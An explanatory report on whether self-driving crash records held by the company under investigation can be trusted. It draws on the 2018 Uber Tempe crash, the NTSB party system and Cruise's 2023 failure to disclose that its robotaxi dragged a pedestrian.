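# Tamper Resistance of Self-Driving Crash Records Held by the Company Under Investigation

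## What a crash record is and who holds it

A crash record is any stored data about a road crash: logs from the vehicle, sensor data, video, and files that the vehicle has sent to a server. When ordinary cars collide, investigators can work largely from tyre marks, damage and witnesses. In a self-driving car, the important decisions happen in software, and the software's log is often the only trace of them. The company that built or operated the system usually has that log. A record holder is a company that holds such evidence while under investigation itself.

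A tamper-resistant record is hard to change, while a tamper-evident record can be changed but lets someone detect the change afterwards. Both properties are easier to provide when the data's owner wants protection from strangers than when others need to check the owner.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how many records a single vehicle can make. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the crash for twenty months. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)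 lists the car's data sources in detail.

### The records one vehicle makes

The simplest crash record on most modern cars comes from the event data recorder (EDR), a factory-fitted function, usually inside the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of speed, throttle and braking data around a crash. General Motors added pre-crash data to some of its 1999 models. It settled on five seconds because an existing unit's memory could hold no more, according to *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions* (Lange, Kelly and colleagues, 2017). By model year 2013, about 96 percent of new light vehicles had an EDR. Investigators can read most of them with a commercial tool from Bosch, without the manufacturer's help. The data describe the car's motion and the driver's inputs, but not what an automated system detected or why it failed to brake.

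Other factory modules also keep small records. In the Tempe Volvo, these covered 8 to 15 seconds, depending on the module. Investigators learned from one of them that the airbags had not fired and that a seat-belt tensioner had tightened 1.7 seconds after the impact. The module that logs Volvo's driver-assistance features held no data on them, because Uber's design switched those features off whenever its own system was driving.

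That system was an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle. Its log was by far the richest source. It recorded when the system detected the pedestrian, how it classified her, what path it predicted for her, and what it planned and did in response. The system based these interpretations on raw data from one roof-mounted lidar (a laser rangefinder), eight radars and eleven cameras. Because a log holds only the software's interpretation of the scene, an investigator without the raw sensor data cannot judge whether a better program would have recognised a pedestrian.

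Uber had also installed a separate fleet-monitoring device, with cameras facing forward, rearward and inward at the operator, and a tablet through which the operator interacted with the ADS. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but according to its data, she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Uber, the company under investigation, supplied this evidence against its own employee.

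Finally, a crash record can include files that the car sends to its maker. Production cars send them too, including cars that a human must still supervise. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es, which transmit data wirelessly to Ford if the owner consents. In the San Antonio crash, one of these data streams covered only part of the trip and ended about five and a half minutes before the impact.

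### Seven steps from sensor to summary

A crash record passes through seven steps on its way to an investigator's report: sensing, logging, upload, storage, extraction, decoding and summary. One example is the record of when the car first detected the pedestrian in Tempe.

Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle. A company may share control of sensing with its suppliers. On this car, a unit from Velodyne, the lidar's manufacturer, did the initial processing of the laser data before Uber's software received them. Uber alone controlled logging. Its engineers decided which values the software would record and how often. If they had chosen not to log each object's predicted path, no one could have extracted it from the log later.

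The company also decides which files leave the car and how long its servers keep them. Police or federal investigators can impound the car and the local copy in it, but this does not secure the data on the servers. Data can also be lost unintentionally during upload and storage. *The Automotive BlackBox* (Strandberg, Arnljung and Olovsson, 2023), a paper by two engineers at Volvo Cars and a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology, proposes a design for a forensic recorder. It notes that a vehicle computer may lose temporary files when somebody switches it off. The proposed recorder saves money by using a circular buffer, in which new data overwrite the oldest, so a car that stays out of network coverage for long enough will lose part of its history.

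An investigator with the legal authority to extract crash data may lack the practical ability to do so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the NTSB alone decides when and how anyone examines evidence or extracts data in its investigations. But Strandberg and colleagues point out that cars have no standard interface for extracting data and no standard format for storing it, so manufacturers build their own tools and an outsider must sometimes desolder a memory chip. Decoding the data raises the same difficulty. In the Tempe investigation, investigators asked Uber for a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, and Uber produced one.

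The last step is the summary, which is what most readers see. NTSB staff wrote the Tempe timeline as a table that lists the pedestrian's classification only when it changed, a sensible choice that the NTSB states in a note. When a company writes the summary, it makes similar choices, and readers can't review them without the underlying data. Selective disclosure, handing over or describing only part of a genuine record, can happen here without anyone altering a file.

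### Four questions inside "has it been tampered with?"

A lawyer or journalist who asks whether a company tampered with a crash record may be asking about the record's integrity, authenticity, completeness or truth, and each requires different evidence.

Integrity means that a record has not changed since a given moment. The usual tool for checking it is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit of the file produces a different fingerprint, and for a sound modern formula, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so if a company computes the first hash a week after the crash, a matching hash a year later doesn't show whether the record changed during that first week.

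Authenticity concerns who made the record. A digital signature addresses it with two linked keys. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed exactly that file. The check identifies the key, but whether it also shows that the file came from a particular car or an honest process depends on who could use the key. Strandberg and colleagues define authenticity as a form of integrity, which is reasonable when the concern is forgery by outsiders. But a file can have integrity without authenticity, or the reverse. A file of unknown origin may be unaltered since an investigator first hashed it, and a company can validly sign a file that it has just edited.

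A crash record is complete if nothing relevant was left out or removed. Design choices can leave gaps as large as those left by deletion. Ford's Mach-E has a feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, that can adjust the car's speed to the posted limit. The NTSB found that, by design, none of the car's recording sources captures whether the feature was on or what speed limit it had detected. Hashing every file in the car would not fill this gap, because the data was never recorded. The missing data was relevant to the second of the two crashes, in Philadelphia, where the car was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB counted Ford's poor integration of speed management with its automation among the contributing causes.

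A record's truth depends on whether the sensor and the software were right in the first place. The Tempe system classified the woman at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The log may show exactly what the software computed, but it was wrong about what was on the road, and investigators could tell because there had been a person in front of the car. Cryptography cannot detect errors of this kind. They can be found only by checking the log against a second source, such as another sensor, a camera or the physical damage.

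Engineering specifications tend to focus on the first two questions. Veitas and Delaere (2018), in *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles*, describe a recorder for automated driving in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard goals of information security. Strandberg and colleagues add privacy and non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can later deny an event or its origin. These lists cover completeness only through availability and protection against deletion, and neither includes truth.

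### Outside attackers and the record holder

Tamper resistance also depends on whom the designer is trying to stop. The security literature focuses mostly on intruders, who are a real threat. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which Karl Koscher and colleagues planted malicious code in a car's communications unit that erased every sign of itself after a crash. Strandberg and colleagues list six kinds of adversary: financially motivated criminals, foreign states, terrorists, insiders, hacktivists and amateurs using other people's tools. They add that a driver may want to destroy evidence. They include the manufacturer, along with police and insurers, among those who need trustworthy data. "Insiders" would cover a dishonest employee, but the list doesn't include a company that itself acts against the investigation.

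In this design, the car encrypts each batch of events, signs it, stores it in a protected unit and uploads a copy. Only a cloud system and its incident response team can use the private key that unlocks the data, so a forensic investigator must ask that team for access. This protects the data well against a thief or a driver who wants to hide his speed. A thief cannot read the file, and if he alters it, the signature no longer matches.

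The response team's fleet-wide role suggests that the manufacturer runs it. If so, a manufacturer under investigation can withhold the key or delay providing it. The manufacturer writes the software that determines what is logged, and can change that software with an update. Because it installed the signing key in the car, it may be able to alter a file and still produce a valid signature for it. The design also allows the copy in the car to be compared with the copy in the cloud, which is a useful check as long as no single party controls both.

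None of this is evidence that any company has done such things. But it does mean that a signature that would rule out tampering by a hacker is only weak evidence that the signer didn't tamper with the record. This also hurts an honest record holder, which has no good way to prove it didn't alter the file.

### The NTSB and its party system

The NTSB deals with this problem mainly through procedure. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent others, but it does not assign blame or liability. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The agency is also small. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, about 400 employees handle about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 rail, road, marine and pipeline cases a year. Its *FY2027 Budget Submission* lists 416 staff at the end of September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024.

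The agency stretches those resources by admitting outside organisations to an investigation as "parties", which supply technical staff and data and work under an NTSB investigator. A company qualifies because its products or employees were involved in the accident, and that involvement also gives it an interest in the result. In the Tempe investigation, the parties were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation.

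The NTSB quickly gains people who know what a given field in a log means. Safety also benefits, because a manufacturer that takes part can learn of a defect early and start to correct it before the final report. In return, the parties' representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold any relevant information and excludes lawyers and insurers' representatives. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must also give the NTSB the findings. Parties check the draft factual reports for accuracy and may propose conclusions, but they take no part in the NTSB's own analysis.

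A company that withholds information can lose its status as a party to the investigation. This is an awkward deterrent, because expelling the company also deprives investigators of the people who can explain its data. The NTSB can still issue a subpoena and enforce it in federal court. But a subpoena works best for a document that investigators already know or suspect exists, and often only the company knows which proprietary logs exist.

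Critics have made the general point for decades. Salon (1999) reported that many saw the use of "potential defendants as key information suppliers" as the NTSB's glaring weakness. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, commissioned a review of aviation investigations from the research institute RAND. The review, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), concluded that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or appear to, and proposed strengthening the party process. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that some experts wanted the NTSB to draw more on government laboratories and universities.

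Defenders of the system argue that every party to an investigation has a conflict of interest and that these conflicts balance out, but this requires at least two parties with opposed interests and independent knowledge. The argument has some force in the Tempe case, where Volvo and Uber had different interests and each had data about the same car. Party status did not lead to leniency there, since the NTSB named both Uber's group and the Arizona transport department among the contributors to the crash. When the NTSB began its investigation of the San Antonio crash, however, Ford was the only company it named as a party, and the only other party was the city's police department.

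## How a conflict of interest can distort a record, and the Cruise crash of 2023

A company that runs robotaxis can lose far more from a crash than the damages it owes the injured person. It needs permits that a regulator can suspend overnight, and money from investors who may wait years for a profit. If it misleads investigators, prosecutors may charge it with a crime. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company about 79 percent owned by General Motors (GM), faced all of these risks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian on October 2, 2023. The director of the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, was due at Cruise's offices the next morning to discuss expanding the company's fleet.

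People other than the company also have a stake in what the record shows. A safety driver who may face prosecution would like the log to show that the software failed, while the company may prefer it to show that the software worked. A supplier hopes that the fault lies in someone else's part. Officials who invited the testing may find it easier to blame one driver than a programme they approved. Within the company, a manager may have a career to protect even when the company would do better to disclose. But the record holder is usually the only one of these that can change what investigators receive.

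### Six ways to distort a record

Editing a log is the crudest method, and it takes a lot of work on a self-driving car because many sensors register the same event. As Cruise's car dragged the woman, its traction control logged an event because her body resisted the motion, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the other three. These details come from an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed it with a state regulator together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Anyone who cut the dragging out of the video would also have had to remove both readings, since leaving either one would contradict the edited video. If an outsider had hashed the file beforehand, any edit would also have produced a mismatched hash.

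Deleting a file leaves a gap, such as a skipped sequence number, missing minutes or an index entry for a file that no longer exists. The server's access log may also show who deleted the file, if the company keeps a detailed enough log. Cruise's incident database could show which employees had opened it, but not which photographs they had viewed.

A company can also let its servers erase the crash data on schedule, which leaves the same gap as the erasure of any other old trip. An investigator needs the retention policy and the date the company learned of the crash to distinguish negligence or intent from routine deletion. Together, they show whether someone should have stopped the erasure.

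Data the car never recorded leaves no gap in the record for investigators to find. The only evidence of the omission is in design documents, or in a feature that acts on a value the car never stores, like the Ford speed control described earlier. Intent is hard to prove because every recorder leaves most things out to save money. Cruise's most complete crash video had no sound, although a remote operator said, according to interview notes, that one could "see and hear the bumps". In its *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), the city's transport agency (SFMTA) later asked the state to set standards for handing over audio as well as video.

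When a company discloses records selectively, every file it hands over is genuine, so evidence of the omission has to come from a longer copy or from messages in which staff discuss which version to send. A slanted summary is even harder to spot because each sentence in it can be true. Seventeen days after the crash, Cruise told a regulator in writing that its car had "attempted to achieve a minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane before its final stop. That sentence was accurate but did not mention that a woman was under the car, which a reader could learn only by watching the accompanying video.

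### When concealment pays

Suppose a company will lose an amount L if the complete record comes out. If it conceals the record, there is a probability p that someone finds out, and it then loses L plus an added penalty F. The expected loss from disclosure is L, and from concealment it is p × (L + F). Concealment pays when

(1 − p) × L > p × F

The left side is the expected liability that the company avoids, and the right side is the chance of detection times the added penalty.

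Suppose the loss a company avoids by concealing evidence, L, is $10 million, and the added penalty if it is caught, F, is $20 million. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the company avoids $9 million on average and risks $2 million, so concealment pays. At 50 percent it avoids $5 million and risks $10 million, so concealment doesn't pay. The break-even chance of detection is L / (L + F), or one in three. If the added penalty is only $100,000, concealment pays unless detection is about 99 percent certain. If detection would instead cost the company a business worth $1 billion, a 1 percent chance is enough to deter it. Small fines therefore deter very little unless detection is nearly certain or the regulator can also take away the company's permit.

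The formula treats a company as one calculating person. In practice, tired people make these decisions within hours without knowing L or p, and some of them would refuse to hide an injury whatever their values. The formula is still useful for judging safeguards, because a safeguard can work by raising p even if it never prevents an edit.

Companies also have reasons to disclose what happened. Many employees usually know about it. More than 200 people, all potential witnesses, joined the online "war room" that Cruise opened after its crash, and many left written messages. Quinn Emanuel later collected over 205,000 documents. The record can also help the company. Within minutes, Cruise had footage showing that a human driver had hit the woman first and fled, but such evidence is unconvincing if people suspect the company of editing its files. Outsiders may also have copies of the record or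 their own footage. One Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone could compare the car's position at impact with its final position in bystanders' videos and work out that it had moved.

### The crash and the footage

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing near Market Street against the signal and paused in the left-hand lane. A Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, and that it might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision.

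The dragging came from errors in the car's ADS. Just before impact, its lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It made its final stop only after a mismatch between its wheels put it into a degraded state.

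Cruise soon had a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. Its staff gave the police a copy, and in exchange the police let them take the car, which held the complete record, instead of impounding it. At a Cruise building, the car uploaded a 45-second video from nine cameras, one of which clearly showed the dragging. The video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

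Meanwhile, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, had made a 4-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. A vice-president for government affairs asked for one that ended once the woman had landed in front of Cruise's car, and received a 12-second version. Quinn Emanuel found that the executives did not yet know that the car had dragged her, and that regulators had probably seen neither clip.

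At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told the war room that the car had moved after the impact. When a colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, he replied "I believe so". More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to correct the company's public statement. An employee wrote that they were "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The clip they showed ended too early for reporters to notice that this was false.

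### What Cruise showed and told each audience

| Audience | Video on October 3 | When Cruise handed over the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 21-second slowed clip, ending at the impact with Cruise's car | Never |
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No request |
| Federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA) | Full video, interrupted before the dragging | October 3 |
| California DMV | In dispute | October 13 |
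| California Public Utilities Commission | None; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without interruption | Shown in the meeting |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is separate from the NTSB, regulates vehicle safety and can order companies to report crashes. Before meeting NHTSA, Cruise's team discussed how to explain the dragging. According to notes from that discussion, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, considered it the "Biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case the regulators asked.

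The regulators didn't ask about the dragging because they had not seen it. Wood played the video two or three times from home, but it kept freezing or going blank. At one point he stopped it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it. Somebody then said that the last thing anyone would want was to move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said this first, and it probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had done this. A Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that the picture had cut out "before the vehicle started moving again". At 1:40 p.m. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video. Less than an hour later it filed the first of its required crash reports, which left out the dragging.

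The DMV meeting is harder to reconstruct. The DMV said in its suspension order that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants said that Wood had played the full video, though the meeting's agenda linked to the 12-second clip. Cruise's own security analysts examined his computer and found that it had contained the full video and other versions, and that he had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which file he had played or whether it ran to the end. Quinn Emanuel concluded that he had probably played the full video and that connection problems may have kept the officials from seeing the dragging. The DMV's description fits that explanation better than it fits either of the shorter clips, which both ended before Cruise's car hit the woman. Most importantly, both sides' accounts agree that nobody from Cruise explicitly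 told the DMV about the dragging.

Cruise telephoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) swore that the caller told her the car had stopped immediately and that he did not offer her a video. The caller says he did offer one. An internal Cruise comment from October 10 supports him, and so does a message he wrote on October 24, though by then Cruise knew that the DMV was angry about the same question. Cruise also told the press that the car had stopped immediately, which gives some support to Kong's account of what the caller said about the stop. Cruise gave the commission the full video on October 19, in response to a formal request.

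At 3:30 p.m. Wood showed the full video to the city's transport, police and fire departments, and the connection held. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Wood replayed the video as many as six times, and Cruise's staff confirmed that the woman had been under the car.

### How the omission came out

On October 5 a reporter from Forbes told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the allegation the next day. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. NHTSA found it in the video Cruise had sent. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) quotes NHTSA as saying it "discovered Cruise had omitted details" after viewing footage it had requested.

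The DMV then demanded footage from all nine cameras. On October 13 Cruise instead showed the DMV a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, without the low front views that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. Cruise's staff say they were trying to meet the DMV's request for a longer video. They also say that a DMV official immediately asked where the nine-camera view was, and that Cruise uploaded the full video the same day. At a meeting three days later, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department, and a highway patrol official said Cruise had a duty to volunteer such facts.

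The full video was a genuine file, and Cruise could have hashed and signed it as soon as it left the car. That would have helped NHTSA trust its copy, but it would not have helped the DMV establish what had appeared on a shared screen ten days earlier. A recording of the meeting would have been more useful for that.

### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, effective immediately. It cited both the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, so it is impossible to say how much of the suspension was punishment for concealment. Cruise then stopped driverless service in all its markets and recalled the software on 950 cars. The chief executive and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), and in December the company cut its workforce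 by 24 percent.

On December 1, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized. The *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days and then misled the public by claiming to have shared the video "proactively". Under the commission's rules, a company can mislead it by omission without intending to. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but in January 2024 the commission's judge asked why it should not pay at least $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Cruise later agreed to that sum, and the commission accepted the modified settlement on June 20, 2024, according to its *CPED Monthly Activity Report June 2024* (2024).

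Claims Journal (2024) called Cruise's $112,500 fine the maximum penalty, and it was the most allowed at $7,500 a day for 15 days. But the California Public Utilities Commission's order also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence. If the commission had applied that law to each of the 15 days, the total could have reached $1.5 million. The commission also declined the city's request for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

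On September 26, 2024, NHTSA signed a settlement that required Cruise to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for two years. NHTSA's *Consent Order* faulted the reports that Cruise had filed one day and ten days after the crash. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, 2023, after GM had urged it to. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it found four others that needed more detail about the ADS or the incident. All four were for low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

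In the last case, a criminal one, Cruise admitted on November 14, 2024, to submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to Shepardson's (2024) Reuters article *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*. Both were part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company meets their conditions. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the offence as providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation.

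The three fines total $2,112,500. Cruise also paid the woman $8 million in a settlement, SFist reported. Suppose hiding the dragging could have saved Cruise the whole settlement, an assumption that favors concealment. If the fines had been the only added cost of getting caught, concealment would have saved money on average at any chance of detection below about 79 percent. The suspension and the loss of trust changed that calculation far more than the fines did.

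### Cruise's explanation

Cruise's staff said they had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video and letting it "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had prevented this. Quinn Emanuel largely accepted this account. It criticised Cruise's leadership harshly but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

Good evidence supports part of this explanation. Minutes after the DMV meeting, and long before the DMV accused Cruise of anything, Wood apologised to a colleague for "the bandwidth issues". Federal prosecutors also accept that technical difficulties prevented the dragging from being shown in the NHTSA meeting. Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video that same afternoon, which a company trying to hide the dragging from the agency would be unlikely to do.

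The failed playback does not explain why Cruise's staff then said nothing, because they had seen it fail and at least one of them knew exactly which part was missing. Before the meeting, NHTSA had asked by email how the car moved "following impact" and whether its system could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. This undercuts the argument, which some made later, that the regulators could have asked.

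The one-day report is the weakest point in Cruise's account, because a bad internet connection can't explain why a written report left out the dragging. NHTSA's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know of the dragging wrote the draft and sent it for approval to Fenrick, to the lawyer who had noticed the video cut out, and to a communications director. The draft came back with the Nissan "deflecting" the woman into the car's path instead of "launching" her, but no one discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates and assumed that a reply about the woman's medical condition covered everything. Some Cruise staff believed that the report needed to describe only the collision itself. Cruise later amended four other reports, which makes it more plausible that the company habitually left out details,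 but Quinn Emanuel found that the form plainly required more.

The meeting with city officials is also weaker evidence of good faith than it looks. Senior staff had worried that the city's transport agency, SFMTA, would leak the video. The colleagues who argued for showing it anyway had not watched it and did not know that it showed the dragging. SFMTA objected to Quinn Emanuel's use of the meeting as proof of Cruise's intentions.

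Two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise employees who saw it for the first time in the city meeting disagreed. One said the second movement was "very obvious", and another compared it to a "jolt of lightning". If the DMV had seen an uninterrupted playback, someone there would probably have asked about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel also heard second-hand accounts that a Cruise participant was relieved after the DMV meeting and said something like "we dodged a bullet". That relief suggests that someone knew the DMV had missed the dragging and was content to leave it that way, though it doesn't prove that anyone had planned this beforehand.

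Quinn Emanuel had its own conflict of interest. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report omits GM's internal discussions. The firm interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete. Quinn Emanuel's report still includes many messages that embarrassed Cruise, and most of the case against Cruise's explanation comes from it. Even with full access to the company, the investigators could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team had seen (Fortune, 2024).

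Ten months after Quinn Emanuel's report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent. The two findings differ partly because the charge covered only the written report to NHTSA, while Quinn Emanuel judged all of Cruise's dealings with officials. The agreement was also negotiated, so no court tested the evidence. But on the written report, Cruise's admission deserves more weight than its law firm's earlier, more cautious finding. The connection problems were real and explain why two groups of regulators probably missed the dragging on screen, but they don't explain why Cruise left it out of two written reports.

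Luu, who published a detailed summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that Cruise's conduct was normal for a technology company and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If so, investigators should expect incomplete disclosure even from companies that have no elaborate plan to deceive anyone.

### Whether developers edit their logs

The agencies that penalised Cruise accused it of leaving out information, not of altering its logs. Cruise's staff made short clips from the footage, but the original stayed intact, and the investigations do not document the company editing a crash log. The Tesla cases covered later involve other kinds of missing data.

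Even if nobody had ever documented an edited log, that would be weak evidence that developers don't edit them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies had each edited a log and that outsiders had a one in ten chance of catching each company. The probability that outsiders would catch none of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent, so there would more likely than not be no public record of the edits.

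The chance of detection is unknown, but it depends heavily on whether anyone outside the company has something to compare the log with. In the Cruise case, NHTSA had the full video within a day and city officials had watched it. If a company edits a log before sharing any data, outsiders may have no original to check it against. To detect the edit, they would need contradictory data from another sensor, a bystander's video, or an employee who discloses it.

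## The Uber crash data: who supplied it and how investigators checked it

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had several records to compare, but Uber supplied most of them, including the only record of what its software detected and decided.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Uber's test car was driving itself north on Mill Avenue, on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph in a 45 mph zone, and she died at the scene. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was unhurt. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

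The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a staff report that preceded the final one, gives more detail on what Uber provided. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), a long article about Vasquez, describes how the police and Uber handled the car.

| Source | What it showed | Who supplied it | What investigators checked it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS log | Detections, classifications, predicted paths, planned actions, speed and steering | Uber | Volvo's modules, for the car's motion only |
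| Sensor playback | Sensor and motion data leading up to the crash | Uber, at the NTSB's request | No outside source |
| ADS cameras | The road around the car | Uber | Fleet-monitoring video |
| Fleet-monitoring cameras | The road and the operator's gaze | Uber; police also seized a memory card | ADS camera video, for the road ahead |
| Tablet data | No touches in the last 19 minutes | Uber | The operator's account |
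| Volvo's control modules | The car's motion, airbag and seat-belt events | Factory equipment in the car | ADS log |
| Streaming records | A show playing on the operator's account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. | Streaming company, to police | The operator's account and the trip times |
| Site observations | A clear view of someone crossing | Police, with NTSB staff present | Positions in the ADS log |

Five of the eight sources came from Uber, and they include every source on what the software perceived.

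### From first detection to impact

Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 10 feet into the road and the car was about 350 feet away. The software labelled her a vehicle. Four-tenths of a second later, the lidar detected her, but the software registered her as a new object and labelled it "other", meaning unknown. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

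At 4.2 seconds the label changed back to vehicle, and by 3.9 seconds the software predicted that it would drive along the lane to the car's left. Over the next second or so, the label switched several times between vehicle and other. At 2.6 seconds it became bicycle, and the software soon predicted that the bicycle would follow the left-hand lane too. At 1.5 seconds the label returned to other. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds it again labelled her a bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and could no longer steer around her.

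Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions, but it stopped using the past positions whenever the label changed. Each time it relabelled the woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as something that had just appeared. The NTSB found that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because Uber's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

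The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which the system could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. No alert told the operator that the pause had begun.

After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision altogether without exceeding Uber's limits, which included a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, or about 0.7 g. Tempe police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road. Since braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow down gradually. Vasquez took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked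 0.7 seconds after it.

The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph before the impact. The software had decided 3.6 seconds before impact to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection. The NTSB could not tell whether the emergency slowdown had also started before Vasquez took over. Without Uber's log, investigators would have known that the car slowed down but not why, and could have mistaken the slowdown for a response to Herzberg.

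### Figures that changed between reports

The NTSB published a *Preliminary Report* in May 2018, two months after the crash. Several of its details differ from those in the final report.

| | Preliminary report, 2018 | Final report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | About 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph | 5.6 seconds before impact, at 44.3 mph |
| Order of labels | Unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | Vehicle, unknown object, vehicle, then further changes |
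| Software recognises the emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Deceleration that counts as an emergency | Above 6.5 m/s² | Above 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking |
| Alert to the operator | System "not designed to alert the operator" | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact |

Neither the automation report nor the final report's account of the recorded data explains these changes. The preliminary report warned that the NTSB might correct the information in it, and some of the changes probably have innocent explanations.

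The change from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds may be a difference of a single data point. In the final timeline, the plan the software made at 1.5 seconds stayed valid for two more data points and had failed by 1.2 seconds, so the points were about a tenth of a second apart. The order of the labels makes sense if the preliminary report covered only the lidar's labels, which began with "unknown object", and the final report added the earlier radar detection.

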